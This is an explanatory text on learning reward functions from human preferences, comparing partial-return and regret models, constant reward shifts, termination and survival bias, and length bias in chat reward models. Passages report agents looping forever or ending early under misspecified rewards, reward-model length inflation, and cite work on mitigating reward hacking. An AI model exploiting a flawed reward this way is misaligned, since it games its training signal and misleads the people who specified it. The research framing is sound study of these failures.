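A small grid world shows how the regret model differs from the partial return model. Every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so two segments of two steps each both have a partial return of −2. One segment moves straight towards the goal and has a regret of 0. The other moves directly away from it and has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. At β = 1, the partial return model gives each segment a probability of 0.5 of being preferred, while the regret model gives the segment that approaches the goal a probability of 0.98.

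Chance requires a different formula. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 50 one time in a hundred, so that buying it loses 0.5 on average and the best decision is not to buy. The formula above gives a winning purchase a regret of −49, as if it were better than optimal. The general version replaces the actual outcome of each step with its expectation:

segment regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

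where Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Buying the ticket now has a regret of 0.5 whether it wins or loses. Some people may well judge by the outcome instead, and for them the first formula could fit better even in a world of chance. Researchers now treat that use of it as a third model, "change in expected return".

The regret and partial return models agree when the steps are deterministic, both segments begin in the same state, and both end in terminal states. The value of the start state then cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, and the terminal states have a value of zero. Trajectory A has a regret of 6 − 6 = 0 and B has a regret of 6 − 3 = 3, so the margin is 3 and the probability is 0.95, as before. The choice of model therefore makes no difference when comparing complete deliveries from the same depot.

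### The delivery-van study

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people, using a simulated delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 on white road or 2 on brick, and a cell could also hold a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these amounts, shown as dollars, by driving the van on practice maps. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers dropped anyone who did poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

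Each model's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual answers, so lower is better. The only fitted parameter was the scale of the reward, and each answer was scored with a scale fitted to other answers.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Segment regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the answer the person gave. The regret model does clearly better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because people could also answer "same". No model of this form can have a loss below 0.69 on that answer.

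A second, more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to its start (rank correlation of at least 0.3), which partial return alone cannot explain.

The researchers then learned linear rewards with six features from the same answers. The regret model is harder to use here because V* is a maximum over policies and so is not linear in w. Recomputing it for every candidate w would require solving the decision process each time. Instead, they calculated in advance the expected feature sums μ(s) from every state s under many policies, and estimated V*(s) as the largest w·μ(s) among those policies.

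With training sets of about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model nearly always led to higher returns. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies did worse than random ones, mainly because it handles episodes of varying length poorly.

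One could object that the model's inventors tested it on a task they designed themselves. They also told people to maximise the van's final profit, which may have encouraged people to think beyond the segment. But they deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most cells, which should put a model that assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour at a disadvantage.

Later data from an overlapping group of researchers also favour the regret model over partial return. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) recruited four new control groups for grid worlds with deterministic steps. In each group, an error-free version of the regret model predicted more of the answers than an error-free version of partial return: 56% against 49%, 69% against 54%, 73% against 60%, and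 70% against 55%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the 2022 study as its reason for generating simulated human labels from change in expected return instead of partial return, but adds no human data on the question.

There is less independent evidence. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a robotics study in which five volunteers compared segments with each segment's return shown on the screen. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. Indirect movements have high regret, which could explain why volunteers rejected them, but they could equally have rejected clumsy ones because the reward was missing a feature.

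### Assuming partial return when people judge by regret

If partial return describes people poorly, it is puzzling that so many systems built on it work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the form

P(first over second) = σ(Σ g over the first segment − Σ g over the second),

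where g is a number attached to each step. Under partial return, g is the reward. Under regret, g is the optimal advantage Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. An algorithm that fits g to people's answers finds whichever of the two produced them. If people judge by regret, the "reward" it learns is really an estimate of the advantage.

Using the advantage as a reward still gives the right policies, provided that the highest value of g in every state is exactly 0. The argument is brief:

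1. No step can earn more than 0, and in every state some action earns 0.
2. The best possible return from every state is therefore 0.
3. An action is then optimal exactly when its own g is 0, and under the true advantage those are the actions that were optimal under the true reward.

The delivery robot provides an example of such a function. Suppose the two routes fork at s1, and route B consists of road, mud, mud, goal. After B's first road step, the robot's best plan is to turn back and take route A, for a return of −1 + 6 = 5.

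| Step of B | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Road | −1 | −1 + 5 − 6 = −2 |
| Mud | −3 | −3 + 7 − 5 = −1 |
| Mud | −3 | −3 + 10 − 7 = 0 |
| Goal | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Most of the penalty now falls on the wrong turn instead of the mud. This makes planning easier, since the robot can take the action with the highest g at each moment. The numbers also depend on this map, so if someone paved over the mud, the advantages would change even though the person's wishes had not.

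Linear learners also cannot represent the advantages in this example exactly. The first step of A has an advantage of 0 and the first step of B has −2, but both have the features (1, 0, 0), so any weights on road, mud and goal give them the same value. A table with a separate entry for each state and action can represent both advantages, and Knox and colleagues used such tables in their gridworld tests. A learner with three features can only find the closest weighted sum, and the theorem gives no guarantee about that approximation. However, in the 2022 study, a linear reward with six features, learned using partial return, did produce near-optimal policies given enough human answers.

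Estimation error matters too, since a learned g rarely has a maximum of exactly 0 in every state. Knox and colleagues compared acting directly on the learned g with planning as if g were a reward, and performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The differences nearly always came from a false incentive to end the episode or to keep it going, and they warn against concluding that it is safe to rely on partial return.

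They also apply the idea to chat models. Developers commonly train a model to give the reply with the highest learned score, ignoring later turns. In a task with many turns, this is correct if the score is an advantage but odd if it is a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats both preference models as mainstream and relies on this equivalence to recover optimal policies.

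### What the person believes about the world and the robot

A person can judge trajectories by regret only if they know what optimal behaviour would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider this a serious weakness, because people often want a machine's help when they don't know the best action. For example, a person may want a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believe that it will reappear on the right if it leaves the grid on the left. They therefore prefer a trajectory that heads left. A learning algorithm that uses the real map and assumes the person judges regret correctly will infer that they like the left edge.

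Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, the partial return plus V(sₙ), where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The algorithm learns V alongside the reward, so a mistaken belief about the left edge ends up in V and leaves the reward intact. Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations of person and learner would yield a reward that matches the person's goals, given unlimited answers:

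| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Regret is not a safe default assumption, because if people judge by partial return, a learner that assumes regret can mistake a higher immediate reward for a good decision. In one example, the learner leaves a good state for a bad one because leaving incurs a slightly smaller penalty than staying for another step, even though every later step in the bad state incurs a large penalty.

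Bootstrapped return looks best in the table, but it has many more unknowns. On a 5 by 5 grid with trajectories of three states, reducing the typical error in the reward to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, took about 15,000 simulated answers. Comparing trajectories that end in the same state speeds up learning, because V then cancels. A linear model for V would also reduce the number of unknowns, but it would require another set of well-chosen features.

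A person's preference may also depend on how competent they think the robot is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. The paper's model replaces the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the person imagines the robot will follow. In a human study, changing people's beliefs about the robot's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

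Dandekar and colleagues add that people often should not assume the robot will act optimally, since trained policies usually don't, and a car trained on a preference for the cliff road could then drive over the edge. *SP3O* (2026) takes a similar middle position between partial return and regret. It assumes only that people understand what follows from the policy they are evaluating, which may require much less knowledge than judging optimal behaviour.

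### Fitting the person to the model

Researchers can also keep the model the same and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried displaying each segment's partial return or regret next to it, training people to calculate one of the two, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

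The table shows the share of answers that an error-free version of the target model predicts.

| Intervention | Target | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
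| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers has the largest effect overall but cannot be used in practice, because calculating them requires already knowing the reward. Training is feasible, but the effect of regret training did not carry over to a new task. People in that group reported more trouble focusing, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The control group's choices were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. In a further test with random teleportation, the new questions had no significant effect on agreement with their intended models.

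Closer agreement between people's answers and the preference model usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. When people were trained on partial return in the original task, their answers fitted that model much better, but the learned rewards still performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the model's insensitivity to constant shifts in reward, which better-fitting answers cannot correct.

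In the original task, each group's answers fitted its own target model best. If training had only taught people more about the reward, their answers should have fitted both models better. The samples are a bigger concern, because the training and question experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group and the researchers excluded many others for poor comprehension or inattention. In the first training experiment they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

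Teaching people a preference rule may also be objectionable if it makes them answer against their own judgement. People trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Such answers are not misleading as long as the algorithm interprets them by the same rule. But these participants had learned the reward from the researchers. People answering from their own wishes may find it harder to separate the rule from what they want.

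### Departures that no single β can describe

All of these models treat errors as noise around the right score, so the better option always has a probability above one half. Inattention can make the worse option more likely. Merker and colleagues model it by giving each feature its own β, so the probability becomes σ(Σ βᵢwᵢ × the difference in feature i). Suppose a person overlooks mud, with β = 0 for mud and β = 1 for the rest. The margin between A and B is then −3 instead of 3, and the person picks the muddy route 95% of the time. Repeating the question doesn't correct the error, because it is systematic.

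The separate values of β bring back the earlier ambiguity, and this time it affects which policy is best. Answers depend on βᵢ and wᵢ only through their product, so a person who doesn't notice mud and a person who doesn't mind it answer identically. Distinguishing the two requires information beyond their choices. Another option is to tell people which features to look at, which improved the learned rewards in Merker and colleagues' user study.

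Some people may rank their criteria instead of adding up features. In interviews for *FARPLS* (2024), a system that helps people label robot trajectories, most participants considered their criteria in a hierarchical order. A strict order, such as safety first and speed only to break ties, cannot generally be written as a weighted sum. If the features are counts and episodes have limited length, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking, but the model then predicts almost no mistakes about safety and many about speed, regardless of the mistakes people actually make.

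Participants also differed in what they considered. Several said they would ignore some specialised measures of robot-arm movement because these seemed unimportant or hard to interpret. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, 2021) likewise got different results for each user when they learned an additional feature from that user's comparisons in a driving task.

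Pooling answers from such people can produce a reward that suits none of them. Suppose half the robot's customers have the true weights and the other half mind a muddy step no more than a road step. At β = 1, the first half prefer A to B 95% of the time and the second half 27% of the time, so 61% of all answers favour A. If the road weight stays at −1, fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers gives a mud weight of about −1.7, which matches neither group's weight (−3 and −1) nor their average (−2). Fitting each person separately avoids the problem, but each person must then answer enough questions to determine all k weights.

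## Comparing trajectories of different lengths

The preference models described so far add up the rewards along each trajectory, so a longer trajectory has more terms in its sum. This causes trouble if the learned reward has a constant shift, meaning it is too high or too low by the same amount at every step. Suppose the delivery robot has learned the weights (1, −1, 12) instead of the true (−1, −3, 10). Each weight is too high by 2, and every step shows exactly one feature, so the learned reward is too high by 2 at every step.

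| Comparison | Steps | Margin under (−1, −3, 10) | Margin under (1, −1, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over G | 5 and 5 | 11 | 11 |
| F over B | 4 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A over B | 5 and 4 | 3 | 5 |
| F over E | 4 and 9 | 3 | −7 |

A and G both take five steps, so the shift adds 10 to each return and the margin stays at 11. Comparisons of A and G therefore fit both sets of weights equally well, however many people make them. But the best behaviour changes, because the true weights give each road step a reward of −1, so the robot should arrive soon. The shift raises that reward to +1, so without a discount the robot can collect an unlimited return by driving up and down the road for ever.

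A has one step more than B, so the shift does change their margin, and at β = 1 the probability of choosing A rises from 0.95 to 0.99. For F and E the shift even reverses the preference. In general, with n₁ and n₂ steps and no discount:

1. A shift of c adds cn₁ to the first return and cn₂ to the second.
2. The margin becomes w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) + c(n₁ − n₂).
3. If n₁ = n₂, the last term is zero and c disappears from the probability of every answer.

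### How much shift the robot can tolerate

The robot doesn't need to know c exactly. If the learned weights are (−1 + c, −3 + c, 10 + c), its best behaviour is as follows:

| Shift | Best behaviour under the learned weights |
|---|---|
| c below −3 | B from s1 and F from s2, hurrying through the mud |
| c between −3 and 0.6 | A and F, as under the true weights |
| c between 0.6 and 1 | A and E, taking the long detour from s2 |
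| c above 1 | Never arriving |

Comparisons of equal length give no evidence about which row applies.

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues prove the general result for "variable-horizon" tasks, in which trajectories of different lengths are possible from at least one state. Most tasks that end on success or failure are of this kind. In such a task, two reward functions can have different best policies and still give each answer the same probability under the partial return model. If all trajectories from a given state have the same length, the shift raises their returns equally and does no harm. A shift that changes which actions are optimal also changes the regret of segments.

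This is why partial return did so badly on the first batch of delivery-van answers. In those 1,437 answers, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of steps before the end of the episode. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best one, learning with partial return scored −12.7 and learning with regret scored 0.999. The scores were the same as on the first batch when the researchers used all the data except the pairs in which a segment ended early, so partial return learned near-optimal driving only when those few pairs were included. This is one map and one dataset, but partial return also did worse without early endings on 100 random grid worlds with simulated answers.

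### Clips of a fixed length

One way to make the shift harmless is to change the task so that episodes never end early. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between clips of one to two seconds. Every Atari clip had 25 steps, and they "removed all variable-length episodes". If a robot fell over, which would normally have ended the episode, they applied a penalty and let the episode continue. They hid lost lives and game endings from the Atari agents.

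They also did this because endings give away information about the task. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls, the algorithm can benefit from that rule without any human feedback. The change also made it safe to subtract the average from the learned rewards, which they did, noting that the comparisons do not determine the rewards' offset.

Subtracting the average is riskier in a task with real endings. Suppose the delivery robot's early clips contain 80 road steps, 20 muddy steps and no arrivals. The average true reward is −1.4, so centring adds 1.4 to every weight and gives (0.4, −1.6, 11.4). Road steps now have a positive reward, so the robot never arrives. A different convention, a very small penalty on the squared length of w, would select (−3, −5, 8), which happens to preserve the best policy here. Knox and colleagues complain that papers using such conventions don't discuss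 the implicit assumptions about what the person wants.

Researchers who use fixed-length clips must also choose a length. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, but for longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. They chose the shortest length at which judging time followed this linear pattern. *PAWS* (2026) still uses short segments of fixed length, because reliable preferences over long trajectories are hard to get.

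*SP3O* analyses the choice of segment length mathematically. If people can view N steps in total, they can compare N/(2L) pairs of segments with L steps each. Errors in people's estimates of what happens after the segment matter most when L is small, but a large L leaves fewer pairs and makes the rewards within them vary more, so an intermediate length is best. In Knox and colleagues' simulations on 30 grid worlds, lengthening segments from 1 to 20 steps clearly helped the partial return model and helped the regret model little, if at all. But they held the number of comparisons constant, so a person would have to watch more steps when the segments were longer.

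### Padding finished episodes

If episodes do end, a designer can instead treat the process as continuing in an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every step has zero features. B then gets a fifth step with φ = (0, 0, 0). Its feature sum is unchanged, so comparing A with the padded B is the same as comparing five steps with four. The shift can't cancel, because the empty step's reward is zero for any weights.

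Knox and colleagues propose this as a stopgap. To get useful pairs, they took segments that reached the end of an episode, dropped the first one or two steps, and added the same number of empty steps. They then asked people to compare the result with the original. For the delivery robot, one such pair would be:

- the last three steps of A: road, road, goal;
- the same ending with one step dropped and one added: road, goal, empty.

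The feature difference is (1, 0, 0), so the answer depends only on the road weight. At β = 1, a person with the true weights picks the second segment 73% of the time, while a person with the shifted weights would pick it 27% of the time.

However, this assumes that the person values the time after a trajectory ends at zero. Knox and colleagues point out that people may not, for instance if finishing frees the machine to do something else useful. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari workers to treat a clip that begins after the player's death as "purely average play", which matches a value of zero only if the average reward is zero.

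A more flexible option is to learn the value of having finished. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) does this for adversarial imitation learning, in which an algorithm learns a reward that separates an expert's steps from the learner's own. It gives the absorbing state its own indicator feature and learns that state's reward. With the same change, the delivery robot would have a fourth feature for being finished, with a true weight of 0. A shift of 2 would then produce (1, −1, 12, 2). The robot would receive 1 per step for wandering and 2 per step for being finished, so it would still do better by arriving.

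This only works if the planner keeps counting rewards after the trajectory ends. Kostrikov and colleagues tried adding these rewards as a single discounted sum, γr/(1 − γ), where r is the reward for each step after the end. This was much less stable than letting the algorithm build up the estimate step by step.

### The bias for or against ending

Kostrikov and colleagues introduced their remedy because the sign of a learned reward can determine whether an agent finishes its task. If every reward is positive, the agent may loop to collect more. If every reward is negative, it may end the episode early to avoid further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects "survival bias" and "termination bias".

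*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for these biases with two tiny tasks in which the agent can either alternate between two states or leave and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two implementations of one imitation algorithm matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second, while a third implementation succeeded only in the second. An algorithm can therefore do well on a benchmark just because its bias suits the task. These implementations learned from demonstrations, but a reward learned from comparisons can have the wrong sign in the same way.

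The same bias explains most of the differences that Knox and colleagues found in 2023 between acting directly on a learned g and planning as if g were a reward. Adding a constant to g does not affect acting directly but can ruin planning.

On 30 random grid worlds with three-step segments, planning did poorly when the data contained no steps from the absorbing state. Padding brought the highest g in each state closer to zero, the value at which the two methods agree. More training data strengthened this effect, but the values never reached exactly zero.

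The researchers then looked for a rule to predict the remaining differences. A loop is a segment that starts and ends in the same state. A planner without a discount never ends if some loop has a positive total g, because it can repeat that loop forever, and it always ends if every loop has a negative total. Under their rule, any difference between planning and acting directly depends on the sign of the loop totals and on whether ending is truly best. They tested the rule on 90 grid worlds with three dataset sizes, two segment lengths, and answers with and without errors. It fitted 73 of the 75 runs in which the two methods performed differently. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal and the difference was below 0.1.

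A designer can use this to check a learned linear reward. For the delivery robot, driving one step along the road and one step back is a loop with a return of 2w_road, which is −2 under the true weights and +2 under the shifted ones. A loop with a positive return is a warning sign if the robot is supposed to finish. The check doesn't prevent the problem, and Knox and colleagues do not know what determines the sign of the best loop's return in a learned g. They report that an arbitrary bias often remains even with padding.

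### Comparing whole episodes

A person who compares complete deliveries sees the difference in length directly. Suppose equal-length comparisons have already determined the differences between the three weights, so that only c is unknown. An error-free preference for A over B then shows that c is above −3, and one for F over E shows that it is below 0.6. The robot behaves correctly exactly when c is between these bounds, because the planner also chooses between complete routes from the same depot.

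Two answers are enough here only because there are so few routes. Whole episodes also take longer to watch than short clips, and it is hard to tell from a single answer about a long episode which step mattered. Earlier studies by Akrour and colleagues asked people about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and report collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

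Some recent work does use full trajectories, but with simulated people, who don't get tired. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares episodes of 100, 192 and 300 steps in three of its tasks. In the fourth, insulin dosing, an episode spans 5,760 steps, so the researchers cut it into three equal parts to save memory. They discard any part entirely after the end of the episode. Those parts would have been informative about the shift, because they directly contrast a finished episode with one still in progress.

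Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 2026 method avoids the viewing problem by describing a trajectory only by its feature sum. They use a language model to generate a plausible range for each feature's total over an episode, and the algorithm samples imaginary trajectories from those ranges. If the features were the robot's step counts, a question might compare (3, 1, 1) with (7, 0, 1), which have five and eight steps. Such a question provides information about the shift and takes seconds to read. The researchers have not yet tested whether people can judge imaginary trajectories sensibly.

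### Fixing one weight

If the designer knows the reward of one kind of step, fixing its weight removes the shift. F and B both have four steps, and their feature difference is (1, −1, 0). Suppose the designer learns from enough noisy answers, with β known to be 1, that the margin is 2, so the road weight is 2 higher than the mud weight. If the designer fixes the road weight at −1, perhaps because a road step uses a known amount of fuel, the mud weight must be −3.

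If the designer wrongly sets the road weight to 1, the same answers give a mud weight of −1, and the robot wanders. No equal-length comparison would reveal the mistake. Padding is a special case of fixing a value. Knox and colleagues restrict their stopgap to the absorbing state because they expect a value of zero to do less harm there than elsewhere.

A designer can also fix a weight without noticing. If mud and goal were the only features, both would be zero on a road step, so the step would have zero reward. This would prevent the algorithm from learning a positive reward for driving on the road, but also from learning a negative one. The closest equivalent of the true weights would be −2 for mud and 11 for the goal. Under these weights, the robot takes the dry detour E from s2, and extra road steps don't reduce its total reward.

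### Discounting

A discount limits what the robot can gain by wandering. Under the shifted weights, driving along the road for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Route A has four road steps before the goal, so its advantage over wandering is

γ⁴ × (12 − 1/(1 − γ)).

This is positive only if γ is below 11/12 (about 0.917). At γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 11.3 for A and 10 for wandering, so the robot delivers. At γ = 0.99, it is only 15.5 for A and 100 for wandering. Knox and colleagues use a discount of 0.999 when planning, to keep the values of endless policies finite, but this robot would still wander at that discount.

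A stronger discount distorts the person's wishes because it devalues distant rewards. At γ = 0.9, the goal reward of 10 at the end of the nine-step route E is worth only 4.3 at the start.

Discounting also doesn't help the algorithm learn the shift. A shift of c raises the return of every n-step segment by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so c still cancels when two segments have the same length. When long episodes differ in length, discounting removes evidence about c. A shift of c changes the margin between episodes of 500 and 1,000 steps by 500c without discounting, but by only about 0.65c with γ = 0.99.

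### Dividing by length

Comparing average reward per step instead of total return can reverse the order of two trajectories. A has a return of 6 over five steps and F has a return of 5 over four, so A has the higher return but F has the higher average, 1.25 against 1.2. Averaging also penalizes pointless wandering too little, since five road steps and five hundred both average −1.

Dividing by length also doesn't solve the original problem. A shift of c adds c to every average, so it now cancels from all comparisons, including those between trajectories of unequal length. The averages of A and B are 1.2 and 0.75 under the true weights, and 3.2 and 2.75 under the shifted ones. The difference is 0.45 both times, so comparing A and B no longer provides evidence about c.

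The total is the right measure for a single delivery, but the average would be right if the robot could repeat either delivery without a break. F would then earn more per step than A, and a constant shift would do no harm because the work never ends.

### Longer answers and higher scores in language models

Developers of chat models train a reward model on people's choices between replies, and these reward models tend to score longer replies higher, as if length were a feature with a positive weight. The cause differs slightly from the delivery robot's, because the reward model gives each reply one score and every prompt gets one reply, so adding a constant to all scores changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly recommends subtracting the average score to stabilise training.

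The bias toward longer replies begins in the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer replies are over-represented among those people chose, and that reward model scores have correlated with length, independently of content quality, since the first such systems. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several superficial biases, along with bold text and exclamation marks.

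Training on such a score can make replies much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled Qwen3-8B's average reply length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word pieces). A method that rescales the reward to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra text was unnecessary for that improvement, at least for this model and benchmark.

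*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three corrections: dividing the reward by length, training the model to ignore length, and using regression afterwards to remove the effect of length. Division can again rank a short, adequate reply above a longer, better one. The other two can also fail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 between reward and length in tests of models trained to have no length bias. A further correction made no statistically significant change to the first two and raised the third to 0.44.

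A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a model is biased, since some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes 2025 experiments by Bu and colleagues, who reduced the correlation by balancing the lengths in the training data or by separating length from the rest of the score. Both methods made the model worse at predicting people's preferences overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply.

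## Estimating the weights

Suppose people with the same wishes compare the delivery robot's routes A and B 20 times and routes E and F 20 times. They choose A 16 times and F 15 times. There are three common ways to turn such answers into weights: find the weights that make the answers most probable, find weights that agree with every answer, or calculate a probability distribution over all possible weights.

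### Maximum likelihood

For answer i, let zᵢ be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one. Choices determine only the product of β and w, so this procedure sets β to 1 and estimates the product as a single weight vector w. The Bradley-Terry probability of answer i is then pᵢ = σ(w·zᵢ).

Maximum likelihood looks for the w that maximises the product of these probabilities. It is easier to minimise the negative logarithm of the product, which is a sum over the answers:

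- loss: L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w·zᵢ))
- gradient: −Σ (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ
- Hessian: Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Answers that have low probability under the current weights contribute most to it. The Hessian, the k-by-k matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves. In any direction v, the curvature is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·zᵢ)². Each term is a square times a positive number, so the curvature is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, and a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

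*Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) points out that the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 1/4 and becomes very small when two scores are far apart. A comparison with an obvious answer therefore adds little curvature and gives little information about the weights.

This procedure is logistic regression on feature differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which each of n items has its own score. That version has n − 1 unknowns and cannot score an item that nobody has compared. Using features leaves only k weights to estimate, and these can also score trajectories that nobody has seen.

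To carry it out:

1. For each answer, subtract the second trajectory's feature sum from the first's. Record a 1 if the person chose the first trajectory and a 0 if they chose the second.
2. Remove any feature whose difference is zero in every row.
3. Start from w = 0 and calculate the probabilities, the gradient and the Hessian.
4. Subtract the inverse Hessian times the gradient from w (Newton's method), and repeat until w stops changing.
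5. Take the square roots of the diagonal of the inverse Hessian as standard errors.

Any logistic regression program can do the last three steps, but the user has to switch off the intercept. An intercept would mean that people favour whichever trajectory comes first, even if the two are identical. A designer who suspects this bias can keep the intercept to measure it, but the intercept isn't part of the reward.

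### The delivery robot by hand

The feature difference is (3, −2, 0) for A minus B and (−6, 1, 0) for F minus E. The goal weight cancels in both, so these answers cannot estimate it. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient for the other two weights is zero:

(16 − 20p₁)(3, −2) + (15 − 20p₂)(−6, 1) = (0, 0).

The two vectors point along different lines, so both brackets must be zero. The model therefore has to reproduce the observed shares, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.75. Their log-odds are log 4 = 1.386 and log 3 = 1.099, which gives two equations:

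3w_road − 2w_mud = 1.386

−6w_road + w_mud = 1.099

1. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives −9w_road = 3.584, so w_road = −0.40.
2. Putting this into the second equation gives w_mud = −1.29.

Newton's method reaches the same answer in three steps from zero: (−0.36, −1.13), then (−0.40, −1.28), then (−0.40, −1.29).

The estimated penalty for mud is 3.2 times the penalty for road, and the true ratio is 3. Both estimates are only about 0.4 times the true weights because the people's choices are noisy. With β = 0.4, people choose the better route 77% of the time, or about 15 times in 20, when its total reward is higher by 3.

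A log-odds estimated from n answers has a variance of 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 0.313 for the first pair and 0.267 for the second. Since w_road is −1/9 times the sum of the first log-odds and twice the second, its variance is (0.313 + 4 × 0.267)/81 = 0.017 and its standard error is 0.13. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.41 for mud.

The two errors have a correlation of 0.80, so the ratio has a standard error of about 0.7, compared with about 1.5 if the errors were independent. The robot chooses A and F correctly for any ratio between 1.5 and 6, as long as road steps have a negative weight.

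These standard errors assume 40 independent answers. If one person answered the same question 20 times and remembered their earlier choices, the true uncertainty would be larger. Automatically pairing trajectories causes a similar problem. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits a linear reward to patients' trajectories by treating every good trajectory as preferred to every trajectory in which the patient was in shock or declined into it. This method would turn 50 good and 50 bad trajectories into 2,500 comparisons.

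### When the likelihood has no maximum

To learn the goal weight, suppose the designer also asks for 20 comparisons of A with G, the trajectory that never arrives, and everyone chooses A. The feature difference is (−1, 0, 1), so these answers add 20 log(1 + exp(w_road − w_goal)) to the loss. This term shrinks whenever w_goal rises, and no other answer depends on w_goal. The loss therefore keeps falling, as the following figures show for road and mud weights held at their estimates:

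| Goal weight | Loss | Standard error of the goal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.99 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 21.35 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 21.26 | 40 |
| 20 | 21.25 | 6,000 |

Statisticians call this separation. It occurs when some direction v has v·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer and v·zᵢ > 0 for at least one. Moving w along v makes at least one answer more probable and none less probable, so no finite w maximizes the likelihood. Here v is (0, 0, 1). The separation is complete if v·zᵢ is positive for every answer and quasi-complete, as here, if it is zero for some. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that an infinite estimate occurs exactly when the data are separated.

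If a person never makes a mistake, their answers are always completely separated, because their true weights can serve as v. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no finite estimate for the most consistent answers.

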